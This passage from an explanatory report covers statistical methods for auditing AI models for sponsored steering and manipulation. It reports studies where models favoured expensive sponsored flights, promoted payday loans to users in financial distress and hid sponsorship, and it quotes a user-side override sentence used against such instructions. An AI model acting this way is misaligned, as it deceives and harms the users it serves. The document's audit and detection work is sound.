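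*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard adjustment, developed for trials that assign whole groups instead of individuals. If each user contributes *m* sessions, the investigator multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% then requires about 61,000 sessions instead of 21,100, from roughly 3,060 users.

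Collecting more sessions from the same users helps less and less. At this correlation, 20 sessions from one person carry as much information as 6.9 independent ones, 100 carry as much as 9.2, and no number can carry more than 10. An investigator with fewer than about 2,100 users could not run this test at the planned error rates even with unlimited records of what each of them was told. (The limit applies to claims about users in general. If the question is only whether the assistant steers one particular manager, differences between him and other people don't matter.)

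*ρ* has to be estimated from the records themselves. In education most values lie between 0 and 0.20, but even a very small correlation can matter when clusters are large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per cluster makes standard errors 3.3 times as large, which is equivalent to losing ten elevenths of the data. A few very heavy users can have the same effect. When cluster sizes vary, the education paper suggests using the largest for *m* to be cautious.

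Real chat records can be less informative than the same number of independent conversations because some users appear repeatedly. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how often a refusal made users of 15 language models abandon a conversation. Treating nearly 30,000 conversations with one version of GPT-3.5 as independent gave a 95% confidence interval for the effect that was at most 12 percentage points wide. Allowing for repeat users widened it to 28 points, about the width expected from less than a fifth as many independent conversations. A simple count of recommendations could lose less precision, because the study used a more elaborate estimation method.

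Counting individual replies instead of sessions overstates the amount of evidence, because each reply depends on the ones before it. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) analysed 202 conversations for textual measures that correlated with manipulation. It found 81 statistically significant associations when it treated every exchange as independent, but only 47 of them remained significant after a correction for dependence within conversations. Some of those 47 may also be spurious, because all 202 conversations came from five people.

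Requests from different users can also be dependent. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that they can share an incident, a cached answer or a snapshot of the documents that the system searches. If the assistant consulted the same out-of-date price list for a week, every recommendation it made that week would share the error. An investigator should therefore keep the user, date and software version with each record, and can then estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole users or whole weeks instead of single sessions.

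### A baseline that is wrong by one point

More data reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistaken baseline. Suppose an impartial assistant would recommend sponsored products 21% of the time, perhaps because firms tend to sponsor products that already sell well. An investigator who believes the baseline is 20% will see a one-point excess and, with enough sessions, will be almost certain that it isn't due to chance. The investigator will be right about that, even though the assistant isn't steering users toward sponsored products.

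The table shows how often the same test would then accuse an impartial assistant, assuming independent sessions.

| Sessions | Chance of a false accusation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 5,340 | 31% |
| 21,100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |

The investigator intended a 1% risk of wrongly finding manipulation. With 21,100 sessions, that risk is 90% if the true rate is 21% for some other reason, because a sample of that size is designed to detect a 21% rate nine times in ten, whatever the cause.

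In the bookshop experiment, the researchers set the baseline by assigning sponsorship at random, which few investigators of a real product can do. If investigators instead estimate the baseline from a sample of impartial recommendations, that sample adds random error, and the one-point comparison then takes about 42,400 independent sessions in each group. Collecting more data reduces the random error but doesn't correct for a comparison group that differs systematically, such as a panel of buyers who care less about delivery times than the firm does.

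To guard against an inaccurate baseline, investigators can decide before testing how far it could plausibly be wrong and treat any smaller excess as uninformative. If the fair rate could be anywhere from 19% to 22%, an observed rate of 21.5% does not show bias, however large the sample, but 41% is still strong evidence of it.

The main limit depends on who is investigating. Language models handle hundreds of millions of conversations a day, according to Kireyev, so the company that runs a popular assistant could collect 61,000 sessions quickly and would be limited by its baseline. An outside researcher with a few hundred volunteers will usually be limited by the number of sessions.

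### Estimating prevalence from unreliable flags

Manipulative conversations are harder to count than sponsored recommendations, which are easy to identify. A language-model judge will miss some manipulative conversations and wrongly flag some harmless ones. If the investigator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can still estimate how common manipulation is from the share of conversations it flags.

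With *p* for the prevalence, *d* for the judge's detection rate and *f* for its false-positive rate, as before, the overall flag rate is

*r* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*p*

With no manipulation at all, the flag rate would equal *f*. Each additional percentage point of prevalence raises it by (*d* − *f*) points. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen argued in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the proportion of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the proportion who have the disease, and they supplied the adjustment.

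When Srivastav and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which tactic to look for, it flagged 88% of manipulative replies and 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of conversations are manipulative, it would flag 10.78% of all conversations (0.88% + 9.9%), compared with 10% if none were, a rise of only 0.78 percentage points.

Detecting that rise takes about 19,700 independent conversations, according to the sample-size formula. When GPT-4.1 isn't given a named tactic, its error rates are worse and detection takes about 54,000. If only one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, detection takes about 1.9 million even when the judge is given the tactic.

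Those numbers assume that the false-positive rate is exactly 10%. It plays the same role here as the baseline did in the count of sponsored products, and a small error in it swamps the signal. If the judge flags 10.78% of conversations, the estimated prevalence depends on its true false-positive rate as follows:

| True false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 9% | 2.3% |
| 9.5% | 1.6% |
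| 10% | 1.0% |
| 10.5% | 0.4% |
| 11% | −0.3% |

Rounding the published rate to a whole percentage point is enough to leave the answer anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%. Prevalence can't be negative, so an estimate below zero means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data, or that chance has pushed the flag rate below *f*. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often produced negative values in COVID-19 surveys.

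The detection rate matters much less when manipulation is rare. If the judge really catches only 70% of manipulative conversations, the estimate rises from 1.0% to just 1.3%. A formula for the estimator's variance, set out by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explains the difference. Suppose humans have labelled *k* manipulative and *h* harmless conversations to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge has then read *n* others:

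variance = [ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*k* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*h* ] / (*d* − *f*)²

At a prevalence *p* of 1%, uncertainty about the detection rate has a weight of *p*² = 0.0001, while uncertainty about the false-positive rate has a weight of 0.98. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that if the judge read unlimited conversations, the only remaining uncertainty would come from the human-labelled set. They recommend labelling a small pilot set, then putting the remaining labelling effort into whichever kind of example reduces the uncertainty most, which here means harmless conversations.

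The Srivastav test set contained 2,000 harmless replies across its ten categories. If the judge's false-positive rate is measured on a set of that size, the standard error of the estimated prevalence can't fall below about 0.85 percentage points, however many conversations the judge reads. An estimate of 1% would therefore be compatible with a true prevalence of zero. To reduce the standard error to 0.25 percentage points, humans would have to check about 23,000 harmless conversations.

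The judge may not be worth that much labelling. If people could recognise manipulation reliably, they could label a random sample of about 1,600 ordinary conversations and estimate a 1% prevalence with the same precision. The judge is more useful when its false-positive rate is much lower, when manipulation is common, or when the same labelled set can be used for many later measurements. Human labels are imperfect too, since the two researchers who labelled the DISARM pilot often disagreed about subtle tactics.

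A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weak point. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data could not rule out a prevalence of zero. About four fifths of the variance came from the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected women.

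### Whether the error rates carry over

The estimator requires the judge's error rates on the conversations under investigation, but investigators usually have error rates measured on other conversations. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays valid even if manipulation is more common in one set than in the other, as long as the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a conversation is truly manipulative. Error rates from a half-manipulative test set could therefore in principle apply to traffic in which manipulation is rare.

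That condition is hard to meet. A judge may miss subtle pressure more often than the blatant kind in a test set, and it may raise more false alarms about investments than about recipes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a related shortcut, which is to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large separated right answers from wrong ones much better for one model (*d* − *f* = 0.38) than for the other (0.09). In one biology comparison, the shared correction confidently ranked the better model below the worse one.

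This limits one way around the false-positive problem, which is to compare two assistants, or the same assistant in two months. If *f* is the same for both, it cancels out, and the difference in prevalence is the difference in flag rates divided by (*d* − *f*). But suppose neither assistant manipulates anyone, and one has a warmer style that raises the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 11%. The comparison would show 1.3 percentage points more manipulation in the warmer one. Labelling a sample from each assistant would expose the mistake, but it would require much of the labour that the comparison was meant to save.

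The correction fails when the judge flags manipulative and harmless conversations equally often, because (*d* − *f*) is then zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found an automated check with this problem in *Catching One in Five*. The check, on an assistant that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand, passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The language model behind the check had often described such defects in its notes, but the developers had not connected its quality scores to the part that issued failures.

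Where the error rates do hold, the estimator gives only the share of conversations that are manipulative. If 1% of 19,700 conversations were manipulative, GPT-4.1 would flag about 2,120, about 170 of them correctly. The investigator could report that roughly 197 conversations were manipulative, including some that the judge missed, and could decide that searching for them was worthwhile. But the company still could not tell which customers to warn, because the estimate would not identify the manipulative conversations.

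## Testing whether recommendations favour someone

The earlier sample-size calculations assumed that an impartial assistant would recommend sponsored products 20% of the time. When testing a real assistant, an investigator has to establish that figure. They can rerun the same cases without the suspected influence, assign sponsorship at random, rank the options independently, or check how the recommended options turned out. Each method can make an impartial assistant look biased or a biased one look impartial, but the errors have different causes, so it helps to use more than one method.

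### Running the same case twice

In a counterfactual replay, the investigator runs a case again with only the suspected influence removed and compares the two answers. In the purchasing manager's case, the investigator would give the assistant the same request and the same four bids twice, once with a line in its instructions saying that Supplier A pays a commission and once without it. The investigator doesn't have to decide which supplier deserved the order, because Supplier A's merits are the same in both runs.

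Pairing the runs also requires far less data. Suppose removing sponsorship changes the answer from a sponsored product to another one in 3% of cases and does the reverse in 1%, lowering the rate of sponsored recommendations from 22% to 20%. At the error rates used before (a 1% chance of a false accusation and 90% power), detecting this effect would take about 1,300 pairs. Comparing separate sets of sessions with and without sponsorship would take about 10,800 sessions in each set. Language models often answer the same question differently on different days, which increases the number of pairs needed. If 6% of answers changed one way and 4% the other, the investigator would need about 3,250 pairs.

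*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied the method to a simulated online travel agency that earns a different commission on each hotel and flight. A program generated small markets with three to five hotels, two or three airlines and up to six travellers, each with a budget. Liu told the language model Qwen2.5-7B to maximise the agency's commission, and it wrote each traveller a message recommending a flight and hotel bundle.

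A second language model played the traveller. It read the sales message and, separately, a template that gave only the bundle, the total price, the commission rate and any extras. After each, it rated how well the bundle suited the traveller, how trustworthy the advice was, and how risky and urgent the purchase felt. A fixed formula then subtracted the price from the bundle's value to the traveller and adjusted the result by up to 5% of the traveller's budget according to the ratings. The bundle was accepted if the total reached a threshold. A message could change only close decisions, so Liu kept only cases near the threshold, which left 143 pairs.

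With Qwen2.5-14B as the traveller, the formula accepted 81 bundles after the sales message and 70 after the template. The pairs divide as follows:

| | Accepted after template | Rejected after template |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted after sales message** | 69 | 12 |
| **Rejected after sales message** | 1 | 61 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, excludes the 130 cases in which the decision stayed the same. If the message made no difference, each of the other 13 decisions would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. Thirteen fair coin tosses split 12 to 1 or more unevenly only 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The estimated effect is (12 − 1)/143, or 7.69 percentage points. An investigator who treated the two sets of 143 decisions as unrelated groups would have missed this effect, because a gap that large between separate groups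 arises by chance about 19% of the time.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveller, five decisions changed, all toward acceptance, and the effect was 3.50 points. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so no result based on five changes could have passed Liu's planned 5% test. After submitting the paper, Liu repeated the test on 270 pairs, drawn from the same body of messages with a looser definition of a close call. Eight decisions changed, again all toward acceptance, and the effect was 2.96 points (*p* = 0.008). This is weaker confirmation than a *p*-value of 0.008 would normally provide, because Liu enlarged the sample after seeing the planned test fall short.

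The comparison is also flawed because the template removed every word of description along with the commission motive. An honest, friendly message might have raised acceptance too. A cleaner replay would have compared the sales message with one written by the same model when instructed to serve the traveller. Liu's simulation included such an instruction, but the replay didn't use it. The template wasn't neutral either. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama rated the fit of bundles described by the template at 0.60 on average, while Qwen rated them at 0.01.

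Other choices also affected the numbers. A filter for refusals and hedging flagged 55.9% of the sales messages, although Liu's limit for a usable set was 20%. Matching the same raw data differently gives 409 pairs and different effect sizes. Because each pair kept the bundle fixed, the replay could detect persuasive wording but not an agency that steered by choosing which bundle to offer.

No people took part, and one author designed the market, the formula and its weights. The 7.69 points therefore measure how the formula responds to a language model's ratings when the decision is close. Liu says the result doesn't show how far real customers would be steered, but also proposes that a compliance report could cite "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That wording would mislead a board, because both runs recommended the same bundle and only acceptance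 changed. The procedure is more convincing than the estimate, and a company could run it on its own assistant with real customers' requests and a better-matched comparison message.

### Assigning the sponsor at random

Researchers who control which options are sponsored can build the baseline into the experiment. They choose the sponsors at random for each session, tell the assistant which ones were chosen, and compare the share of recommendations that go to sponsored options with the share an impartial assistant would give them. The bookshop experiment got its 20% this way. A popular title is sponsored in some sessions and not in others, so the effect of its popularity cancels out across sessions.

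In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with sponsors chosen at random. Each trial offered a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The instructions encouraged the assistant to favour sponsors but did not require it to. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

The sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so random assignment cancelled any preference for a particular airline but not a preference for expensive flights. A replication helps to separate a preference for sponsored flights from a preference for expensive ones. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models, ten of them open-weight (free to download and run) and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It also tested adding a short sentence,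 of at most thirty tokens (words or word fragments), to the customer's request.

| Addition to the customer's request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
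| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request to ignore sponsorship comes closest to a counterfactual replay. It doesn't mention price, so it shouldn't stop a model that simply tends to recommend expensive flights. Since it cut the rate from 46.9% to 3.7%, the sponsorship instruction probably caused most of the original recommendations.

Asking for a comparison table first almost eliminated the effect. Among 1,000 pairs of trials on the open-weight models, the request turned 465 sponsored recommendations into unsponsored ones and did the reverse in 6. The same sentence also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well alone, although the paper's title credits the table. The purchasing manager, who also cares about delivery times and returns, therefore can't conclude that a table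 would protect him. One model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, still recommended the sponsored flight in 8% of trials.

They also found that, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. An auditor who replayed cases with a smaller commission, instead of removing the sponsorship, would have found little difference and might have cleared the assistant.

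The replication also tested a harmful product, with much worse results. A user described being in financial distress, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted these loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. An adviser acting for the user would presumably almost never recommend such a loan, so a fair share is the wrong standard here.

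Maier and colleagues treat this case as an exception to their remedy because, they argue, people in distress cannot shop around. They did not test this, as they tried the added sentences only on flights. They also counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against a lender would count as promoting it. After reading 30 replies, they put the overcount below 2%. By the rule of thumb given earlier, even 30 replies with no errors would be consistent with an error rate as high as 10%, though an error of that size would hardly change the conclusion.

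Randomly assigning the sponsor shows how a model treats a sponsor under the researchers' instructions, but not whether a company has given its own assistant such instructions. It also provides no baseline for a real product, because its sponsors aren't chosen at random.

### Ranking the options independently

Another way to set the standard is to work out what a good adviser would have recommended. The investigator lists the user's stated needs, and experts or a formula rank the options on those needs without seeing which are sponsored. If sponsored options appear higher in the assistant's recommendations than in this ranking, the assistant may be steering users towards them. The method works on old records and requires no control over the assistant.

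Someone still has to decide what the ranking should reward. Reimers and Waldfogel, in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call a platform's rankings biased if the outcomes fall short of the highest attainable weighted sum of consumers' and sellers' gains from trade. Under that definition, a ranking that is fair when sellers' profits get a lot of weight can be biased when they get less. The purchasing manager's firm would presumably give Supplier A's profits no weight.

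Where a platform has enough data, investigators can estimate the best ranking from customers' behaviour instead of asking experts. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) describes such tests for platforms that sell their own products alongside other firms'. Researchers first estimate how customers would respond to different rankings, for example by randomly varying which products they see, then check whether the platform gives its own products more exposure than the ranking with the best estimated results would.

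Whether an adviser looks biased can depend heavily on the reference used to judge the advice. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) used a reference formula that ranked shares by combining scores for competitive advantage, compounding and valuation. In a set of invented companies, ranking by competitive advantage alone, or by valuation alone, tended to reverse the formula's order, so an honest adviser who cared mainly about valuation would have looked badly biased. Departing from the reference is not good evidence of bad advice either. In a test on past prices, investing equal amounts in every share earned slightly more than the reference portfolio (22.8% a year against 20.7%), although the difference in risk-adjusted returns could have been chance.

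### Advice that can be followed and advice that is fair

Barbieri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a person could act on the advice at all. They call a recommendation valid, or admissible, if it stays within the available cash, respects the portfolio's limits, avoids needless fees and cites only facts the adviser received. They scored validity separately from stability (how much repeated runs agree with one another) and from agreement with the reference.

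The agreement and admissibility scores differed widely. One artificial adviser, built to match the reference, had an agreement score of 0.94, but only 58% of its recommendations were admissible. A typical fault involved fees, which can differ even when two recommendations both name sensible shares. If a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of it in an order, investing $900 in one share costs $2.50, while splitting it into two orders of $450 costs $5.

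Real models had similar trouble. On 24 deliberately difficult cases, each run three times, GPT-5.5 gave admissible advice 60% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 53%. GPT-5.5 split orders wastefully or placed orders too small to justify the fee, while Opus often left out the amounts. When Barbieri and colleagues supplied the fee calculations, the rates rose to 100% and 99%.

None of these checks measures who benefits from a recommendation. An assistant that always chose the permitted fund with the highest commission could pass all of them, and it would score highly on stability because its bias is consistent. Inadmissible advice can also be impartial. GPT-5.5's wasteful splits would have earned the broker extra fees, but poor arithmetic is a more likely cause than steering, because the splits stopped once the model was given the correct sums. Auditors should count inadmissible recommendations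 separately but keep them, since errors that repeatedly benefit the same party deserve a closer look.

### Checking how the favoured options turned out

The outcome test examines what happened after people followed the advice. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for lending. If a bank demands more of one group of applicants, the members of that group who get loans should repay them more often. Similarly, if the purchasing manager's assistant holds Supplier A to a lower standard, it will recommend some of that supplier's weaker bids, so orders from Supplier A should go wrong more often than orders from other suppliers.

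The test needs only delivery and returns records, but many of them. If 10% of the manager's 66 other orders went wrong, nearly 30% of the 34 from Supplier A (about ten orders) would have to go wrong for the difference to be significant at the 1% level used earlier. The test also works only if the user loses something measurable. Bookshop customers kept their books at much the same rate whether or not the assistant had pushed them, so an outcome test there would not have detected the pushing.

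More seriously, averages can mislead even with unlimited data. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay and in the other 64%, only because the first group includes more applicants who are far above that threshold. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank held the first group to a higher standard, although it applied the same threshold to both.

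Economists call this infra-marginality. A difference in standards shows up in borderline cases, but the average includes everyone who passed comfortably. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, describes the same difficulty in hiring, where an auditor can't observe how qualified the candidates were and sees the performance only of those who were hired. Likewise, the manager never learns how Supplier B would have handled the orders it didn't get. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that infra-marginality could make the test misleading in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They proposed estimating the decision-maker's standard and the spread of cases together, but Gaebler and Goel note that the results are sensitive to the choice of statistical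 model.

Gaebler and Goel's remedy is to combine the outcome test with a comparison of how often applicants from each group get loans. In their example, the group with the better repayment record also gets loans more often, so the two tests point in opposite directions and the investigator draws no conclusion. An assistant's recommendations would be suspicious if it recommended Supplier A more often and Supplier A's orders turned out worse.

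They prove that when the tests agree, the conclusion is correct, provided that the share of candidates from one group steadily rises or steadily falls as candidates get better. If that condition fails, both tests can be wrong. Suppose an assistant approves any bid with at least an 80% chance of going well. All of Supplier A's bids have an 82% chance, while half of Supplier B's have a 95% chance and half have 60%. The assistant approves all of A's bids but only half of B's, and A's orders fail 18% of the time compared with 5% for B's. Both tests indicate that the assistant favours A, even though it applied the same standard to both suppliers.

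Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, bail and police searches, but they didn't check product recommendations. An assistant that picks one of four bids also compares them with each other rather than with a fixed threshold, so the guarantee wouldn't automatically apply.

### What to record besides the choice

An assistant can promote a sponsor without recommending it outright. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues had customers ask to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. They also recorded whether the assistant described the sponsored flight more favourably, left out its price, or failed to disclose that it was sponsored.

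These measures ranked the models differently. When Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the sponsored flight, it almost never described it more favourably, but it did not disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of cases and did not disclose the sponsorship in under 40%. An audit that used only one of these measures could have cleared either model, depending on which one it used.

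For each recommendation, an auditor should therefore record the order of the options, the length of each description, any caveats, and whether the assistant gave the price and disclosed any sponsorship. Differences between options in the same conversation are the most informative, as they were in the bookshop.

Omitted alternatives are harder to record because they don't appear in the conversation. If the assistant's software retrieved nine bids and the manager saw four, the auditor needs the list of nine. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell whether the assistant had dropped every serious rival to Supplier A before ranking the remaining four bids impartially.

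All these measures need a baseline, just as the final choice does. A complicated product may deserve a longer description, so a gap of thirty words means little until the auditor has checked whether it disappears when the sponsorship is removed. Replays and random assignment can provide that comparison for length or caveats, as they can for choices.

A program can count words and positions, but assessing disclosure and tone usually requires a language-model judge, which may be unreliable. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges agreed well on whether an assistant had mentioned the sponsored flight, but poorly on whether it had concealed the sponsorship. A judge should be given only what the user saw. In an early version of the replication, the judge's input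 also included the models' private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and the judge recorded that nearly every customer had been told about the sponsorship.

Recording more also creates more chances to find a suspicious pattern by accident. With twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an impartial assistant will look suspicious on one of them on average. It is safer to name the main measure before opening the records and to treat the others as leads to check on new data.

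## Auditing assistants from outside

Most of the tests described so far require control over an assistant's instructions or access to its records. Regulators, journalists and academics usually have neither. They can't run a full counterfactual replay, for example, because they can't delete a sponsorship deal from instructions that the company keeps secret. But they can question the assistant as any customer can and record the answers. If they repeat the questions and change one thing at a time, such as the date, the provider or the kind of customer, they can learn a good deal about how its advice varies. The main difficulty is that the answers also vary when nothing has changed.

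### One question, three answers

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited the shopping advice of popular chatbots. The researchers chose 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots, typically about eight words long, and sent each one three times to each of five services without correcting the spelling. The services were the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the versions of both for software developers, and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places in many of its search results. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 answers. Nearly all the missing answers were AI Overviews, which the researchers could recover in only 134 of 351 searches.

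The three consumer services presented their advice differently. Among answers that recommended a product, 79% of ChatGPT's stated a preference in the first person ("my pick would be..."), compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% and 48% for the other two. These gaps are wide enough to see even with three repetitions.

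The products themselves were much less stable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products in both by the number of different products in either. When they asked ChatGPT the same question twice, the average overlap was 0.178. If each answer listed five products, that would mean one or two in common. Gemini's overlap was 0.287 and AI Overviews' was 0.421. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

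Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did. An auditor who asked each service once would have seen only the difference between services and could easily have attributed it to the providers. An auditor comparing customers can make the same mistake. To learn whether an assistant recommends more expensive phones to people who seem rich, an auditor has to ask the same question several times as each customer, then check whether the answers differ more between customers than between repeats.

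An auditor who relies on a single answer can also miss the behaviour. Suppose an assistant recommends a particular sponsored phone in 30% of its answers to a question. Asking once leaves a 70% chance of not seeing the phone. Asking three times reduces that chance to 34%, and asking twenty times reduces it to less than 0.1%.

The audit doesn't show whether any of the services steered people. Nobody ranked the products on merit or established which manufacturers had paid for anything, so there was no baseline for the recommendations. Even with one, 351 answers per website would be too few to find a small bias. If the fair rate of sponsored recommendations were 20%, a test of that size would reliably detect an increase only if the rate reached about 28%. This assumes independent answers and the error rates used earlier.

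### Why developer access is a poor substitute

Auditors often use an application programming interface (API) instead of the consumer websites. An API lets a program send questions directly to the provider, so auditors can choose the model, fix its settings and automate thousands of requests. However, the answers may differ from what consumers see.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the sites that ChatGPT and Gemini cited as sources on their websites with those cited through their APIs. They sent each question to the website and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. The cited sites overlapped by an average of 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of Gemini pairs, the two answers had no source site in common.

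Part of that mismatch is ordinary variation, since the sources also change when the same service gets the same question again. The repeats provide the right comparison:

| | Website asked twice | API asked twice | Website compared with API |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.0% | 37.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemini | 29.8% | 43.0% | 14.8% |

For both providers, an answer from the website and one from the API overlapped about half as much as two answers from the website did. Timing can't explain this difference, because the repeated requests were usually around two hours apart, while the website and API requests were almost simultaneous.

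The differences were also systematic. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com more often, while its website relied more on technology reviewers. An auditor with only API data might have overstated how often ChatGPT sends shoppers to brands' own marketing. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube as a source.

It isn't clear why the two routes differ. The researchers chose API models to match the websites as closely as they could, but the ChatGPT website doesn't show logged-out users which model they're using. When asked, the chatbot named the model the researchers were using through the API, but they couldn't verify its answer. They also compared the two routes only on sources, so the products may match more or less closely than the sources did.

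API access still partly solves the problem of omitted alternatives. ChatGPT's API reports every page its web search returned, about 37 per question on average, although the final answer cites only about three. An auditor can therefore see when a rival's page was available but not cited, but can't see which pages influenced the answer.

### Asking the same questions every week

An audit describes an assistant at one moment, and companies change their assistants often. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Metaxa and Engler therefore argue that researchers should question language models daily or weekly, on many topics, and keep a permanent record. The article is about political information, but the argument applies equally to recommendations.

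They give four reasons, abbreviated as DEEP. Models are dynamic, because their answers vary at random and companies can adjust the models unannounced. Their output is ephemeral, so if nobody asked a chatbot a question last month, nobody can find out now what it would have said then. Models are embedded in larger software, including filters that can alter or block an answer, so the same model may behave differently in two products. They are also increasingly personalised through stored memories of each user.

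The second reason is the most persuasive for detecting steering. If an assistant begins favouring Supplier A in March and an investigator becomes suspicious in June, the investigator needs the assistant's answers from February as a baseline. Only someone who was already collecting those answers can provide them.

Metaxa and Engler run a project called AI Watchman, which asks language models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. Its preliminary results suggest that in August 2025 GPT-4.1 may have become much more likely to refuse questions related to Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose and then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler say that such data can't prove a causal link but may indicate internal policy decisions at the companies.

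When a project watches so many topics, some brief spikes will occur by chance, and a few of those will probably coincide with news events. A spike is more convincing if it persists or appears across several wordings of the question.

The most immediate obstacle is the number of requests required. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary research indicates that each question needs 15 to 25 repetitions for a reliable result. Asking five assistants one question on each of 200 topics, 20 times each, takes 20,000 requests. Doing this weekly would take about a million requests a year, and doing it daily would take over seven million, before adding other languages or devices. Detecting a one-point rise in sponsored recommendations requires 21,100 sessions, or more than a thousand different questions asked 20 times each, even if every repetition counted as independent evidence. Monitoring through an API would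 be easier, but the results would describe a service that most consumers don't use.

Auditing also carries a legal risk. Some social media companies have sued researchers, and Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may do the same. They want legislators to explicitly protect auditing and monitoring, companies to offer cheaper access for research, and foundations and universities to pay for shared infrastructure. They note that companies have a reason to resist, because access makes public criticism possible, but argue that companies that cooperate could improve their products and reputations.

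### A test for changed answers

An auditor who has collected an assistant's answers in two different weeks needs a way to tell a real change from random variation. Counting works if the auditor knows what to count, such as refusals or mentions of a sponsor. A change in political or religious slant is harder to count because it may appear only in tone and emphasis.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test that other researchers had designed for finding out whether a chatbot was using a stolen system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. It works as follows:

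1. The auditor writes several open-ended questions on a topic and collects *k* answers to each before the suspected change and *k* answers to each afterwards.
2. A separate program converts every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The auditor averages the embeddings from each period and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
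4. For each question, the auditor pools the old and new answers, shuffles them, deals them into two new groups of *k* and recalculates the similarity. Many repetitions of this step show how far apart the averages would be if the date made no difference.
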